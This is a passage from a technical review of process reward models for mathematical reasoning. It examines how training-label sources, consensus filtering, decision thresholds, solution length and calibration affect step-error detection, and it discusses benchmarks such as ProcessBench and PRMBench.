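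The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels doesn't fit this explanation. It passed 95.0% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4.0% of the errors. LLemma-7B is presumably the weaker completer, so its labels should have led to more false alarms, not fewer. The two sets of rollout labels also cover different problems and solutions, and no experiment here separates these factors. The base model matters as well. The released Math-Shepherd PRM, which has a different base model, scores 23.8 on Omni-MATH.

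Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge, is about ten times as large as the PRM trained on its labels, so some of the benefit of judge labels may come from copying a more capable model. When prompted directly on ProcessBench, with a majority vote over eight attempts, the judge scores 76.2 on GSM8K and 52.2 on Omni-MATH. This 24.0-point drop is close to the PRM's drop of 24.8. The similarity could be a coincidence, but it suggests that a PRM inherits the weaknesses of the judge that labels its data.

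Human labels gave the best result with the fewest samples. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label quality, because PRM800K, the human-labeled set, also has different problems and solutions from the other training sets. But all of its problems come from MATH, so training on the Olympiad collections can't explain the PRM's lead on them.

### Keeping only the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues then combined their two automatic methods in a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the judge put the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge labels.

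The filter therefore reduced the amount of training data needed, but it didn't clearly improve on the judge alone. The released PRMs, which lose only about 16 points from GSM8K to Omni-MATH, also use the filter. It is unclear how much of that smaller loss comes from the filter, because the released models were also trained on a different amount of data than those in the 860,000-solution experiment.

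Keeping only the solutions on which the rollouts and the judge agree may also favor certain kinds of solution. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025), which compares reward models across 14 domains, found that this consensus filtering changes the distribution of solution lengths. Long solutions have more places where the two methods can disagree, so the filter could plausibly remove too many of them.

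Filtering also affected whether hard labels worked better than soft ones. In an early trial, PRMs trained on either kind averaged an F1 of 40.2. Zhang and colleagues later labelled 3 million samples and filtered them down to 1.5 million. The two kinds again performed similarly before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. The researchers' explanation is that a step is either correct or not, and a soft label such as 0.6 on a correct step blurs that distinction. Soft labels based on eight continuations are also imprecise, with a standard deviation of about 0.18 if the completer succeeds half the time.

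To catch lucky successes, Zhang and colleagues required more than one success before calling a step correct. On the unfiltered data, the more successes they required, the worse the PRM did. A stricter rule rejects more wrong steps that the completer repaired, but it also rejects more correct steps that the completer couldn't build on. The second effect seems to have outweighed the first.

### Learning from final answers

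*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* tests how much cheap final-answer labels can add to a small set of human step labels. Its model, RSP, learns from a fifth of PRM800K, mixed with three times as many solutions that have only an answer label. At each step *t*, RSP estimates the probability $\alpha_t$ that the step breaks a sound solution and the probability $\beta_t$ that it repairs an unsound one. The probability $p_t$ that the solution is sound after step *t* is then

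$$p_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,p_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(1-p_{t-1}), \qquad p_0 = 1$$

The answer label trains the value of *p* after the last step. That value depends on every earlier $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the training signal also reaches the earlier steps. A right answer can also follow from a mistake that is later repaired, so the model can fit the label without treating every step as correct.

All the models below use Qwen3-4B as their base. OVM gives every step the label of the final answer, and CRM, an earlier design, estimates where the first error occurs.

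| Model | Training labels | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average F1, all four collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised PRM | steps | 69.8 | 47.9 | 56.6 |
| OVM | answers | 49.9 | 28.2 | 37.6 |
| RSP, answers only | answers | – | – | 56.2 |
| Joint-Supervised PRM | steps and answers | 70.1 | 52.8 | 61.5 |
| CRM with answer labels | steps and answers | 73.8 | 24.4 | 46.3 |
| Pseudo-Label PRM | steps and its own predictions | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
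| RSP | steps and answers | 73.5 | 57.1 | 65.8 |

The most surprising result is that RSP without any step labels averages 56.2, almost equal to the PRM trained on human step labels and nearly 19 points above OVM. How a model uses answer labels evidently matters a great deal. However, the paper gives only the average for this version, so its loss on hard problems is unknown. The answer labels were also unusually clean, because they came from a dataset already filtered with a 72-billion-parameter reward model to keep high-confidence solutions. This filtering should have removed some solutions that reached right answers through wrong steps.

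RSP lost 21.9 points between GSM8K and Omni-MATH with step labels alone and 16.4 with answer labels added, but CRM with answer labels lost 49.4. CRM cannot represent the repair of a wrong step, so it assumes that a right answer means every step was correct. Most of the difference must come from something other than this assumption, because RSP makes the same assumption when $\beta_t$ is fixed at zero and still averages 64.5.

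The link between steps in RSP is also weaker than one might expect from the formula. The equation for $p_t$ can be written as $p_t = \beta_t + \kappa_t\,p_{t-1}$, where $\kappa_t = 1-\alpha_t-\beta_t$. In the trained model the median $\kappa_t$ is 0.092, so a typical step passes on less than a tenth of any change in the previous probability. The signal from the answer weakens at the same rate as it passes back through the steps, but blocking it still lowers the average F1 from 65.8 to 61.8.

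The pseudo-label baseline failed almost completely. Its F1 was 2.1, which means that its error accuracy or its correct-solution accuracy was at most 2.1%. It trained on the same human step labels but ignored the answer labels on the other solutions. Instead, the PRM labelled the steps in those solutions, counting a step as correct if it scored the step at least 0.9 and as wrong if it scored the step at most 0.1. The baseline likely failed because self-labelling began at the start of training, when the PRM's confident scores were unreliable, and its early mistakes then became training labels. A version that first trained on human labels alone might have done better, so the result is only weak evidence against pseudo-labels in general.

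### Solutions by reasoning models

A PRM learns from the solutions in its training data as well as from their labels, so a new kind of solver may also reduce its accuracy. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on solutions from four standard mathematical models and three reasoning models. Reasoning models write long, exploratory reasoning and often check or revise it before answering.

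The solver generated five candidates for each step, and the one the PRM scored highest became part of the solution. The table shows the percentage of problems solved without and with this guidance.

| Solver | Type | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | standard | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | standard | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
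| NuminaMath-7B | standard | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | standard | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | reasoning | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | reasoning | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |

The standard models improved in all twelve comparisons, while the reasoning models got worse in eight of nine. In the ninth, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B gained 17.5 points on OlympiadBench, which contradicts the claim that PRM guidance consistently fails to help reasoning models. Several of the declines are small, and a drop of one or two points on MATH500's 500 problems could easily be chance. Qwen3-8B also had almost no room to improve on MATH500, where one unguided attempt solves 74% of the problems and four solve only 75%.

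A change of solver isn't enough to cause the failure. Zhang and colleagues built this PRM's training data from solutions by Qwen models, yet the PRM also helped Mathstral, NuminaMath and DeepSeekMath. This is some evidence against the idea that rollout-based training limits a PRM to one family of solvers, although this PRM's training also included the consensus filter. DeepSeekMath had also been trained with reinforcement learning, but it had no separate thinking phase, so Dontsov and colleagues suspect that the long exploratory style causes the failure, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

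They looked for traces of this style inside the PRM. For each solver, they collected 12,000 steps and trained a simple linear model (a probe) at each layer to predict the PRM's score from its internal activity. With standard solvers, the probes predicted almost nothing in the early layers and were most accurate in the second half of the network. With reasoning models, the probe at the second layer already explained more than 60% of the variance in the scores. Early layers mostly reflect surface features of a text, so the PRM may be scoring the reasoning models' solutions largely by their appearance.

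To find out which properties of the text matter, Dontsov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many features, each active only occasionally. At layer 15, 50 features responded much more strongly to text from reasoning models than to text from standard ones. Forty of these responded to whitespace, punctuation, special characters and similar formatting, and the other ten responded to mathematical content or the structure of mathematical discussion.

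This evidence is weaker than it seems because the selection picked out features that distinguish the two kinds of text, which obviously differ in formatting. A feature can detect unusual line breaks without affecting the score. Dontsov and colleagues don't report switching the feature off to see whether the score changes, which would be needed to show that it has an effect.

The experiment also doesn't measure first-error localisation, because it has no labels for wrong steps. A PRM could locate errors well but still be a poor guide for a reasoning model, which may make a mistake and correct it a few steps later. A PRM that flags the mistake is correct, but steering the solver away from that step may not improve the final answer. ProcessBench can't test this because all twelve of its solvers are ordinary instruction-tuned models. A proper test would need human step labels on reasoning models'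 solutions and a rule for whether a corrected mistake still counts as an error.

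## How thresholds and solution length affect the verdict

Poor training labels make a PRM's scores less accurate. Some of the accuracy lost on harder problems could also come from the decision rule that turns those scores into a verdict. The rule uses a fixed threshold, which may not suit every set of problems. It also checks every step, so a longer solution gives it more chances to flag a correct step as wrong.

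### When a threshold doesn't carry over

Suppose a PRM scores nearly all correct steps in grade-school problems above 0.8 and nearly all wrong ones below 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 then works well. On harder problems, the same PRM might give some correct steps lower scores, between 0.6 and 0.7. The four solutions below are invented, with steps counted from 0.

| Solution | Scores of steps 0, 1, 2 | First wrong step | Verdict at 0.7 | Verdict at 0.5 | Verdict at 0.3 |
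|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85, 0.62, 0.78 | none | step 1 | all correct | all correct |
| B | 0.90, 0.81, 0.74 | none | all correct | all correct | all correct |
| C | 0.88, 0.79, 0.41 | 2 | step 2 | step 2 | all correct |
| D | 0.80, 0.66, 0.22 | 2 | step 1 | step 2 | step 2 |
| F1 | | | 50 | 100 | 67 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the PRM raises a false alarm on solution A and stops too early on D. At 0.3 it does neither, but it misses the error in C. At 0.5 every verdict is right, so in this example changing the threshold restores all the lost accuracy.

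Changing the threshold can't fix every failure. A fifth, flawless solution with step scores of 0.85, 0.38 and 0.77 would pass only with a threshold of 0.38 or lower, which would miss the error that scores 0.41 in solution C. No single threshold gets both solutions right, because the PRM has scored a correct step below a wrong one. The loss that remains after refitting the threshold therefore comes from the scores themselves.

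Evaluators choose thresholds in different ways. *ProcessBench* used the threshold with the best F1 on GSM8K for the two Skywork models, and used the other PRMs' own right-or-wrong predictions. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) follows VisualProcessBench, a benchmark of step errors in problems with images, and picks one threshold per model for the best F1 over all sources of problems together. That threshold may not be the best one for any single source.

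### Refitting the threshold on harder problems

Zheng and colleagues tested how much the GSM8K threshold had lowered the Skywork models' scores by choosing the best threshold for each collection separately. Each cell below gives the result with the GSM8K threshold, then with the refitted one.

| Model | Collection | Error accuracy | Correct-solution accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | MATH | 43.8 → 44.1 | 69.2 → 70.9 | 53.6 → 54.4 |
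| | OlympiadBench | 17.9 → 18.9 | 31.9 → 48.1 | 22.9 → 27.1 |
| | Omni-MATH | 14.0 → 14.4 | 41.9 → 58.1 | 21.0 → 23.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | MATH | 37.9 → 38.2 | 65.3 → 70.4 | 48.0 → 49.5 |
| | OlympiadBench | 15.4 → 15.3 | 26.0 → 47.5 | 19.3 → 23.1 |
| | Omni-MATH | 13.6 → 14.0 | 32.8 → 58.5 | 19.2 → 22.6 |

The threshold explains little of the drop in F1. Skywork-PRM-7B loses 47.9 points between GSM8K and OlympiadBench, and refitting the threshold recovers 4.2 of those points. On Omni-MATH, refitting recovers 2.1 of the 49.8 points lost. These gains are optimistic because Zheng and colleagues chose each threshold on the same solutions they scored.

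The larger model raises fewer false alarms. Its accuracy on correct solutions rises by 16.2 points on both Olympiad collections, recovering about a third of its loss on OlympiadBench and two fifths of its loss on Omni-MATH. F1 barely reflects this gain because error accuracy is so low.

Error accuracy hardly changes with the refitted thresholds, apparently because two effects cancel out. The refitted thresholds are evidently lower, so they must miss some errors, but they also prevent false alarms on the correct steps before an error, as in solution D above.

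Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a more recent PRM, shows a similar loss. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used 100 labelled solutions to adjust the model's scores and choose a cutoff. Its F1 still fell from 81.1 on GSM8K to 64.5 on Omni-MATH. This is a loss of 16.6 points, compared with 16.1 in the model's published results.

They did the same with a model from their company, FuturixAI. This model picks among named options in a single pass and was not trained on step labels. Without labels, its F1 fell from 85.8 on GSM8K to 71.6 on Omni-MATH. With 100 labels, it fell from 81.6 to 73.7. The loss shrank from 14.2 points to 7.9, but two thirds of that reduction came from a lower GSM8K score. We would expect this pattern if they used one cutoff for all four collections, though a sample of 100 labels could also produce it by chance. If the cutoff was shared, separate cutoffs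 might have helped the Qwen PRM somewhat more.

### The cost of extra steps

A flawless solution passes only if the PRM passes every step in it. If the PRM wrongly flags each correct step with probability *p*, a flawless solution of *n* steps passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = (1-p)^n$$

The estimates below apply this formula to figures from Zheng and colleagues, who did not make the calculation. Skywork-PRM-7B passes 82.9% of the flawless GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps, so *p* is about 3.6%. If *p* stayed the same on OlympiadBench, where flawless solutions average 8.7 steps, the model would pass about 73% of them, but it passes 31.9%.

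| PRM | *p* on GSM8K | OlympiadBench: predicted / observed | Omni-MATH: predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 3.6% | 73 / 31.9 | 76 / 41.9 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 1.7% | 86 / 71.1 | 88 / 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 0.9% | 92 / 87.3 | 93 / 86.3 |

On OlympiadBench, Skywork-PRM-7B loses 51 points of accuracy on correct solutions, and solution length accounts for about 10 of them. The PRM800K model loses 8 points, of which length accounts for about 3. The rest of each loss requires a higher rate of false alarms per step, *p*. To match the observed figures, *p* would have to rise from 3.6% to about 12% for the Skywork model, but only from 0.9% to about 1.5% for the PRM800K model.

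Skywork-PRM-7B loses 51 points on OlympiadBench, about 10 because of solution length, 16 because of the threshold and 25 because of worse scores. On Omni-MATH it loses 41 points, about 7 from length, 16 from the threshold and 18 from worse scores. The division is rough because the best threshold depends on length. A PRM that has to pass nine steps in a row needs a lower threshold than one that has to pass five. There is no published refit of the threshold for the PRM800K model, so the remaining 5 points of its loss could come from either the threshold or the scores.

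The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how often false alarms stop a PRM before it reaches an error. Suppose three correct steps precede the first error. With a 12% chance of a false alarm at each step, Skywork-PRM-7B would pass all three 67% of the time. Its error accuracy on OlympiadBench is only 17.9%, so early false alarms can't be the main reason for its failures, unless it flags correct steps much more often in flawed solutions than in flawless ones. The PRM800K model would pass all three about 95% of the time, so nearly all its failures must come from accepting the wrong step as correct.

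These estimates assume that every solution in a collection has the average length and that false alarms occur independently at each step. Both assumptions probably exaggerate the effect of length. When lengths vary, short solutions raise the overall pass rate more than long ones lower it, so the prediction is a little above 73%. When false alarms cluster in a few confusing solutions, extra steps cause fewer additional solutions to be wrongly flagged.

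The formula also assumes that *p* is the same for early and late steps, which could cause an error in the opposite direction. A PRM that becomes less reliable late in a solution would do worse on long solutions of any difficulty. GSM8K has too few long solutions to test this. Only 1.6% of its flawless solutions have ten or more steps, compared with 27.1% in OlympiadBench.

### Why calibrated scores still raise false alarms

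Calibrating the scores so that, for instance, 80% of steps scored 0.8 are correct does not by itself control false alarms, because calibration concerns the average step at a given score, while a false alarm depends on the lowest score in the whole solution. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) studied this problem using scores for the steps of agents and a mathematics solver. They wanted to stop attempts that would end in a wrong answer while flagging no more than a chosen share of the successful ones.

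One experiment on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, had a 40% limit on false alarms. Flagging an attempt whenever its score dropped below 0.4 caught 84% of the failures but also flagged 60% of the successes. Calibrating the scores with labelled examples did not keep false alarms within the limit either.

Setting the threshold from whole solutions did work. Sadhuka and colleagues took the lowest score in each successful attempt of a labelled set, and chose a threshold that only the permitted share of these scores would fall below, with a margin for sampling error. This accounts for length automatically, because the lowest score tends to be lower in longer attempts. It cut false alarms to 12%, but caught only 36% of the failures. Their full method, which first compares the whole sequence of scores so far with those of successful and failed attempts, caught 78% with 31%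 false alarms.

The guarantee holds only if new attempts resemble the labelled ones, so a threshold set this way on GSM8K would carry no guarantee for longer Olympiad solutions. The method also predicts whether an attempt will succeed, but doesn't identify the first wrong step.

### Calibration on unfamiliar problems

Most research on PRM calibration compares scores with the chance of reaching the right final answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, estimated that chance by having the solver continue from each step eight times. They then computed the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the scores into bins and averages the gap between score and success rate:

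$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{mean score}_b - \text{success rate}_b\,\big|$$

The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B before and after recalibration. The MATH500 problems resemble the PRM's training problems, while the AIME problems come from harder American competitions in 2024 and 2025.

| Solver | MATH500 | AIME 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.236 → 0.004 |
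| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 → 0.152 | 0.284 → 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 → 0.141 | 0.401 → 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 → 0.086 | 0.355 → 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 → 0.091 | 0.476 → 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 → 0.086 | 0.508 → 0.069 |

Before recalibration, the error was larger on AIME for five of the six solvers, and nearly all of it was overestimation. For R1-Qwen-7B, the scores were about 50 points too high on average.

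Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of the AIME problems in a single attempt, so it has almost no chance of success even after a correct first step. If a PRM gives that step 0.95, the score is reasonable as a judgement of the step but far too high as an estimate of the solver's chance of success. The error is therefore not a failure to find wrong steps. After recalibration the score should be close to 0, and any ordinary threshold would then flag this correct step as wrong. The low score is useful for deciding how many attempts a solver needs, which was Park and colleagues' aim, but it would probably harm first-error localisation.

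Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate these two sources of error. Let *r* be the PRM's score, $q_1$ the chance of success for the model that produced the training rollouts, and $q_2$ the chance for the solver in use. Then

$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2)$$

The first bracket is the PRM's own error, and the second comes from the change of solver. Qiao and colleagues ran tests on mathematics problems with images. When they kept the solver the same, the errors were centred on zero for familiar problems and much larger for a geometry collection left out of training, so unfamiliar problems alone make the scores worse. When they used a weaker solver, the scores were too high on familiar problems, and by even more on unfamiliar ones.

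Simple corrections can't undo this kind of damage. Temperature scaling, a standard method, divides the log-odds of every score by the same constant, so a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 and no verdict changes if the threshold is 0.5. Other corrections that preserve the order of the scores can change verdicts only in ways that a new threshold could. Park and colleagues found that such methods typically failed on AIME. They got the results in the table by fine-tuning the PRM on solutions to 500 MATH training problems, which lets it use the problem's text and change the order of the scores. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that another learned correction also reduced calibration error overall on AIME, except where the PRM was already well calibrated.

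Calibrating scores against step correctness is closer to what finding the first error requires, but it isn't enough. Using 100 labelled solutions, Agnihotri and Kapoor reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to 0.012 over all 16,548 labelled steps in *ProcessBench*, but F1 was still 16.6 points lower on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K. ECE is an average over all steps, so it can be low even when the PRM scores some wrong steps in hard problems above correct ones.

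A correction learned in mathematics may also fail in other subjects. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested this on judgements of final answers rather than steps, using two judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. They fitted the correction on MATH and applied it to general knowledge, instruction following, graduate-level science and code. The correction worsened the calibration of the first judge, an ordinary prompted model, in all four subjects, raising its ECE on instruction following from 0.199 to 0.300. The second judge, their own model, improved in all four, though its ECE on code fell only from 0.162 to 0.142. Before the correction, when this judge's confidence in an answer was above 90%, it was right only 76% of the time in science and 74% in code. They suspect that it lacks the knowledge to judge these answers, which adjusting its scores could not supply.

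## Inserted errors of different kinds in mathematics and science

ProcessBench can't isolate a single cause of the loss, and its labels show where an error is but not what kind it is. *PRMBench* comes closer to a controlled experiment. It uses a language model to insert errors of a chosen kind into correct solutions, so the kind of error changes while the problems and the writing stay much the same.

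### How GPT-4o inserted the errors

The correct solutions come from both the training and test parts of PRM800K. GPT-4o received a problem, its answer, the correct steps and a description of one kind of error. It then changed or added steps, and sometimes changed the problem, so that the solution looked plausible but contained that error. It also listed the wrong steps. The benchmark has 6,216 cases with 83,456 labelled steps. Solutions average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong.

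The cases fall into nine categories in three groups. The simplicity group covers redundant steps and circular reasoning. The soundness group covers claims that contradict known facts, contradictions between steps, rules used in a domain where they don't apply, and false claims made with great confidence. The sensitivity group covers missing conditions, deceptive statements that look almost right, and alternative correct solutions. This last category contains no errors and consists of 165 solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview.

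A few cases show how different these faults are. One problem says that a scoop of gelato costs 1,200 lire or $1.50 and asks what 1,000,000 lire are worth. The original solution divides 1.50 by 1,200, multiplies by 1,000,000 and gets $1,250. In the redundant version, GPT-4o added two steps that repeat the division and the multiplication. Both steps are true and the answer is still right, but both count as wrong. In the overconfident version, the solution reaches $1,250, but this is followed by a claim that "after a closer look" the result should be 12,500. To create a missing-condition error, GPT-4o changed the equation |*x* − 3| = 5 to (√(*x* − 3))² = 5 but kept the old method. The solution still gives *x* = 8 and *x* = −2, although −2 would put a negative number under the root.

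Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and accepted the inserted error in over 92% of them. If the rest are similar, up to about 500 cases have a faulty modification. Some of the accepted errors may also be easy to spot from their wording alone. In the benchmark's example of a contradiction between steps, the altered step begins with the words "Incorrectly substitute".

The labels can be odd even where the inserted error is real. In one case, the problem is to find a product of four cosine expressions, and GPT-4o added a detour through the formula for the sum of two sines. The formula in step 9 is a true identity, but the step is labeled "wrong" because the problem involves a product. Step 15 is also labeled "wrong", though it gives the correct final value, 1/8. Step 16, where the solution notes that the mistake didn't change the result, is labeled "correct". Math-Shepherd's PRM gave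 the true identity a high score, which is an error under these labels but would be reasonable for a model that judges whether a step is true.

### What PRMScore measures

PRMBench requires a verdict on every step, not only the location of the first error. Let *C* be the number of wrong steps that a model flags, *M* the number of wrong steps it passes, *P* the number of correct steps it passes and *A* the number of correct steps it flags. PRMScore combines two F1 scores of the ordinary kind, based on precision and recall:

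$$F_1^{\text{wrong}} = \frac{2C}{2C+M+A}, \qquad F_1^{\text{correct}} = \frac{2P}{2P+M+A}$$

$$\text{PRMScore} = w_1 F_1^{\text{wrong}} + w_2 F_1^{\text{correct}}$$

The paper doesn't give the two weights, but its detailed results are consistent with equal weights. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B has an F1 of 45.1 on wrong steps and 91.4 on correct steps, and its PRMScore of 68.2 is the average of the two. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) also describes the score as an arithmetic mean.

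About 84% of the steps are correct, so nearly any model gets a high F1 for correct steps. A program that marked every step correct would score 91.5 on correct steps and 0 on wrong ones, for a PRMScore of about 46. Tossing a coin for each step would give a PRMScore of about 43. Flagging 16% of the steps at random would give 50, the figure PRMBench uses for random guessing, so a PRMScore in the high forties is no better than chance.

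PRMScore also penalises models for behaviour that first-error localisation doesn't measure, such as missing later errors. The Qwen PRMs' training data contained no steps after the first error. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flags the first wrong step in 48.5% of flawed solutions but only 38.7% of all wrong steps, which implies that it flags about 30% of the later ones.

Its false alarms show a similar effect. The model flags 6.2% of correct steps overall, but its score of 99.4 on the flawless alternative solutions implies that it flags only about 1% of the steps there. Some of the difference may come from the solutions having different writers. But many of the false alarms are probably on steps that follow an inserted error and that GPT-4o counted as correct, like step 16 in the cosine case, which all four models in the paper's discussion flagged.

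### Which errors PRMs miss

Three volunteers scored 83.8 on a sample of 450 cases, with one person judging each category. The best prompted judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o1-mini, both scored 68.8, although o1-mini's result covers only 394 cases. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 68.2. The average over 14 PRMs was 57.7, and Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 47.0. All these models date from early 2025 or before. The PRMs differ far more in PRMScore than in best-of-N selection, where they perform almost equally well.

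The table leaves out the alternative correct solutions, where PRMs average 95.3 simply by accepting nearly every step. The last column gives the share of wrong steps that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flags.

| Inserted fault | Humans | PRM average | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Wrong steps flagged by the Qwen PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 80.2 | 50.5 | 50.4 | 68.5 | 5.4% |
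| Circular reasoning | 81.7 | 52.9 | 58.8 | 63.8 | 22.8% |
| Contradicts known facts | 84.8 | 61.5 | 73.7 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Contradicts another step | 85.0 | 58.1 | 71.1 | 71.3 | 54.5% |
| Rule from another domain | 81.3 | 56.3 | 72.2 | 71.0 | 58.7% |
| Confident false claim | 86.1 | 64.2 | 78.6 | 71.8 | 64.1% |
| Missing condition | 81.6 | 54.4 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 24.1% |
| Deceptive statement | 82.1 | 59.5 | 71.2 | 65.7 | 44.3% |

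Gemini's small overall lead over the Qwen PRM comes entirely from the two simplicity categories. On the other six, the PRM averages 71.2 and Gemini 68.8. The comparison on redundancy isn't quite fair, because the judges had instructions to score each step's redundancy separately, which a PRM that outputs a single correctness score can't do.

Correctness training may even teach PRMs to accept redundant steps. PRMBench notes that the steps marked neutral in PRM800K are often redundant, and Zheng and colleagues counted neutral steps as correct when they trained their PRM on this data. The ProcessBench guidelines don't count a repeated calculation as an error if it is correct. Low scores on redundancy therefore mostly reflect a different definition of "wrong step" rather than a failure at the task these PRMs learned.

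Missing conditions are a more serious weakness, because they can make an answer wrong and the Qwen PRM flags fewer than a quarter of the wrong steps. Gemini does no better. Each step may look standard even though the solution never checks something it needs to. The omitted case in the *Hard2Verify* proof by Claude Sonnet 4 was the same sort of error, but it arose naturally instead of being inserted.

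The categories differ in where the errors occur as well as in the type of error. Confident false claims first appear at step 11.4 on average, and missing conditions at step 6.2. In PRMBench, two PRMs, Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B, caught more errors the later these came, while two prompted judges were about equally good at every position. So confident false claims may score highest partly because they come last. If a PRM's scores simply drift downwards over a long solution, it will catch more late errors but also raise more late false alarms. The published results don't break down false alarms by position.

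Some PRMs had also been trained on the original solutions. A model trained on PRM800K may have learned the correct version of a solution as an example of good reasoning, which could make it more likely to flag the altered text or more likely to accept it because it looks familiar. Pisano and Navigli left all such models out of their PRMBench tests for this reason. The original PRMBench results show little sign of a large advantage. Llemma-PRM800k-7B scored 52.0, slightly above the 50.5 of Llemma-MetaMath-7B, a PRM from the same family.

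### The bias towards passing steps

Most of the PRMs pass correct steps reliably and wrong steps nearly as often.

| Model | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps flagged | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 60.1 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 95.0% | 13.0% | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 93.8% | 38.7% | 68.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 51.5% | 61.1% | 47.0 |
| Average of 14 PRMs | 82.4% | 35.5% | 57.7 |
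| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 66.8 |

ReasonEval-7B misses almost four in five wrong steps, while Math-Shepherd errs the other way and flags nearly half of the correct ones. The average PRM accepts correct steps about as often as GPT-4o does but flags far fewer wrong ones, so the PRMs are worse at telling correct steps from wrong ones, not just less likely to flag steps.

The decision threshold could still explain part of the bias, because the PRMBench team used each model's specified threshold and didn't refit it. The paper prints two incompatible results for Skywork-PRM-7B. In one, the model passes 88.5% of correct steps, flags 42.7% of wrong ones and scores 65.1. In the other, it passes 30.1%, flags 79.7% and scores 36.2. These look like results from the same PRM at two thresholds, though the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The Skywork figures below come from the first set, which matches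 the paper's main results.

### Errors in planning, deduction and checking

*SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by what the faulty step was meant to do. It divides reasoning into six patterns: restating the problem, breaking it into parts, gathering the relevant facts, deducing, checking earlier steps, and combining results. It then splits these into 20 types of error. In its opening example, a solver plans how to solve a differential equation but leaves out the step that fixes the constant *C*. A PRM accepts the faulty plan in step 2 and flags only step 5, where the omission leads to a wrong deduction.

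To get solutions with labelled patterns, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 19,000 existing solutions and trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the rewrites. This model then solved new problems from GSM8K, Omni-MATH, OlympiadBench and the high-school and university parts of MathBench. They kept a solution if the answer was right and GPT-4o approved every step. GPT-4o then inserted the errors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.7% of the altered solutions, which left 2,995. Human annotators checked a tenth of the cases and agreed with Gemini's verdict on 93.3% of them.

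The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 68.0 overall. It did worse on planning errors, scoring 61.7 on incomplete plans, 58.4 on unsound plans and 51.6 on plans with unnecessary parts. GPT-4o scored 69.9, 66.1 and 60.0 on the same types. GPT-4o may have an advantage because it inserted the errors, but DeepSeek-R1, which had no part in making the benchmark, also beat the PRM on all three (63.4, 67.1 and 64.4).

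Plans come early in a solution, so PRMs' lower scores on plans than on deductions may reflect the position of the errors rather than their type. The next table gives the average position of the first error for each pattern and the score of ReasonEval-7B, averaged over the error types in that pattern.

| Reasoning pattern | Average first wrong step | Average number of wrong steps | ReasonEval-7B |
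|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the problem | 1.5 | 4.2 | 50.9 |
| Breaking it into parts | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.4 |
| Gathering facts | 3.1 | 2.9 | 53.9 |
| Deducing | 5.4 | 3.0 | 64.0 |
| Checking | 6.9 | 3.8 | 63.0 |
| Combining results | 7.2 | 2.0 | 73.2 |

The score rises almost steadily as the error appears later in the solution, just as ReasonEval-7B did better on later errors in PRMBench. An early error also tends to cause more wrong steps after it, and the model has to flag them all if the scoring covers every step. Skywork-PRM-7B shows no such trend (it scores between 38 and 48 on every type), so position can't fully explain the scores. But the results don't separate the effect of the reasoning pattern from that of position, which would require inserting planning errors late in a solution and deductive errors early.

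### The same faults in biology, chemistry and physics

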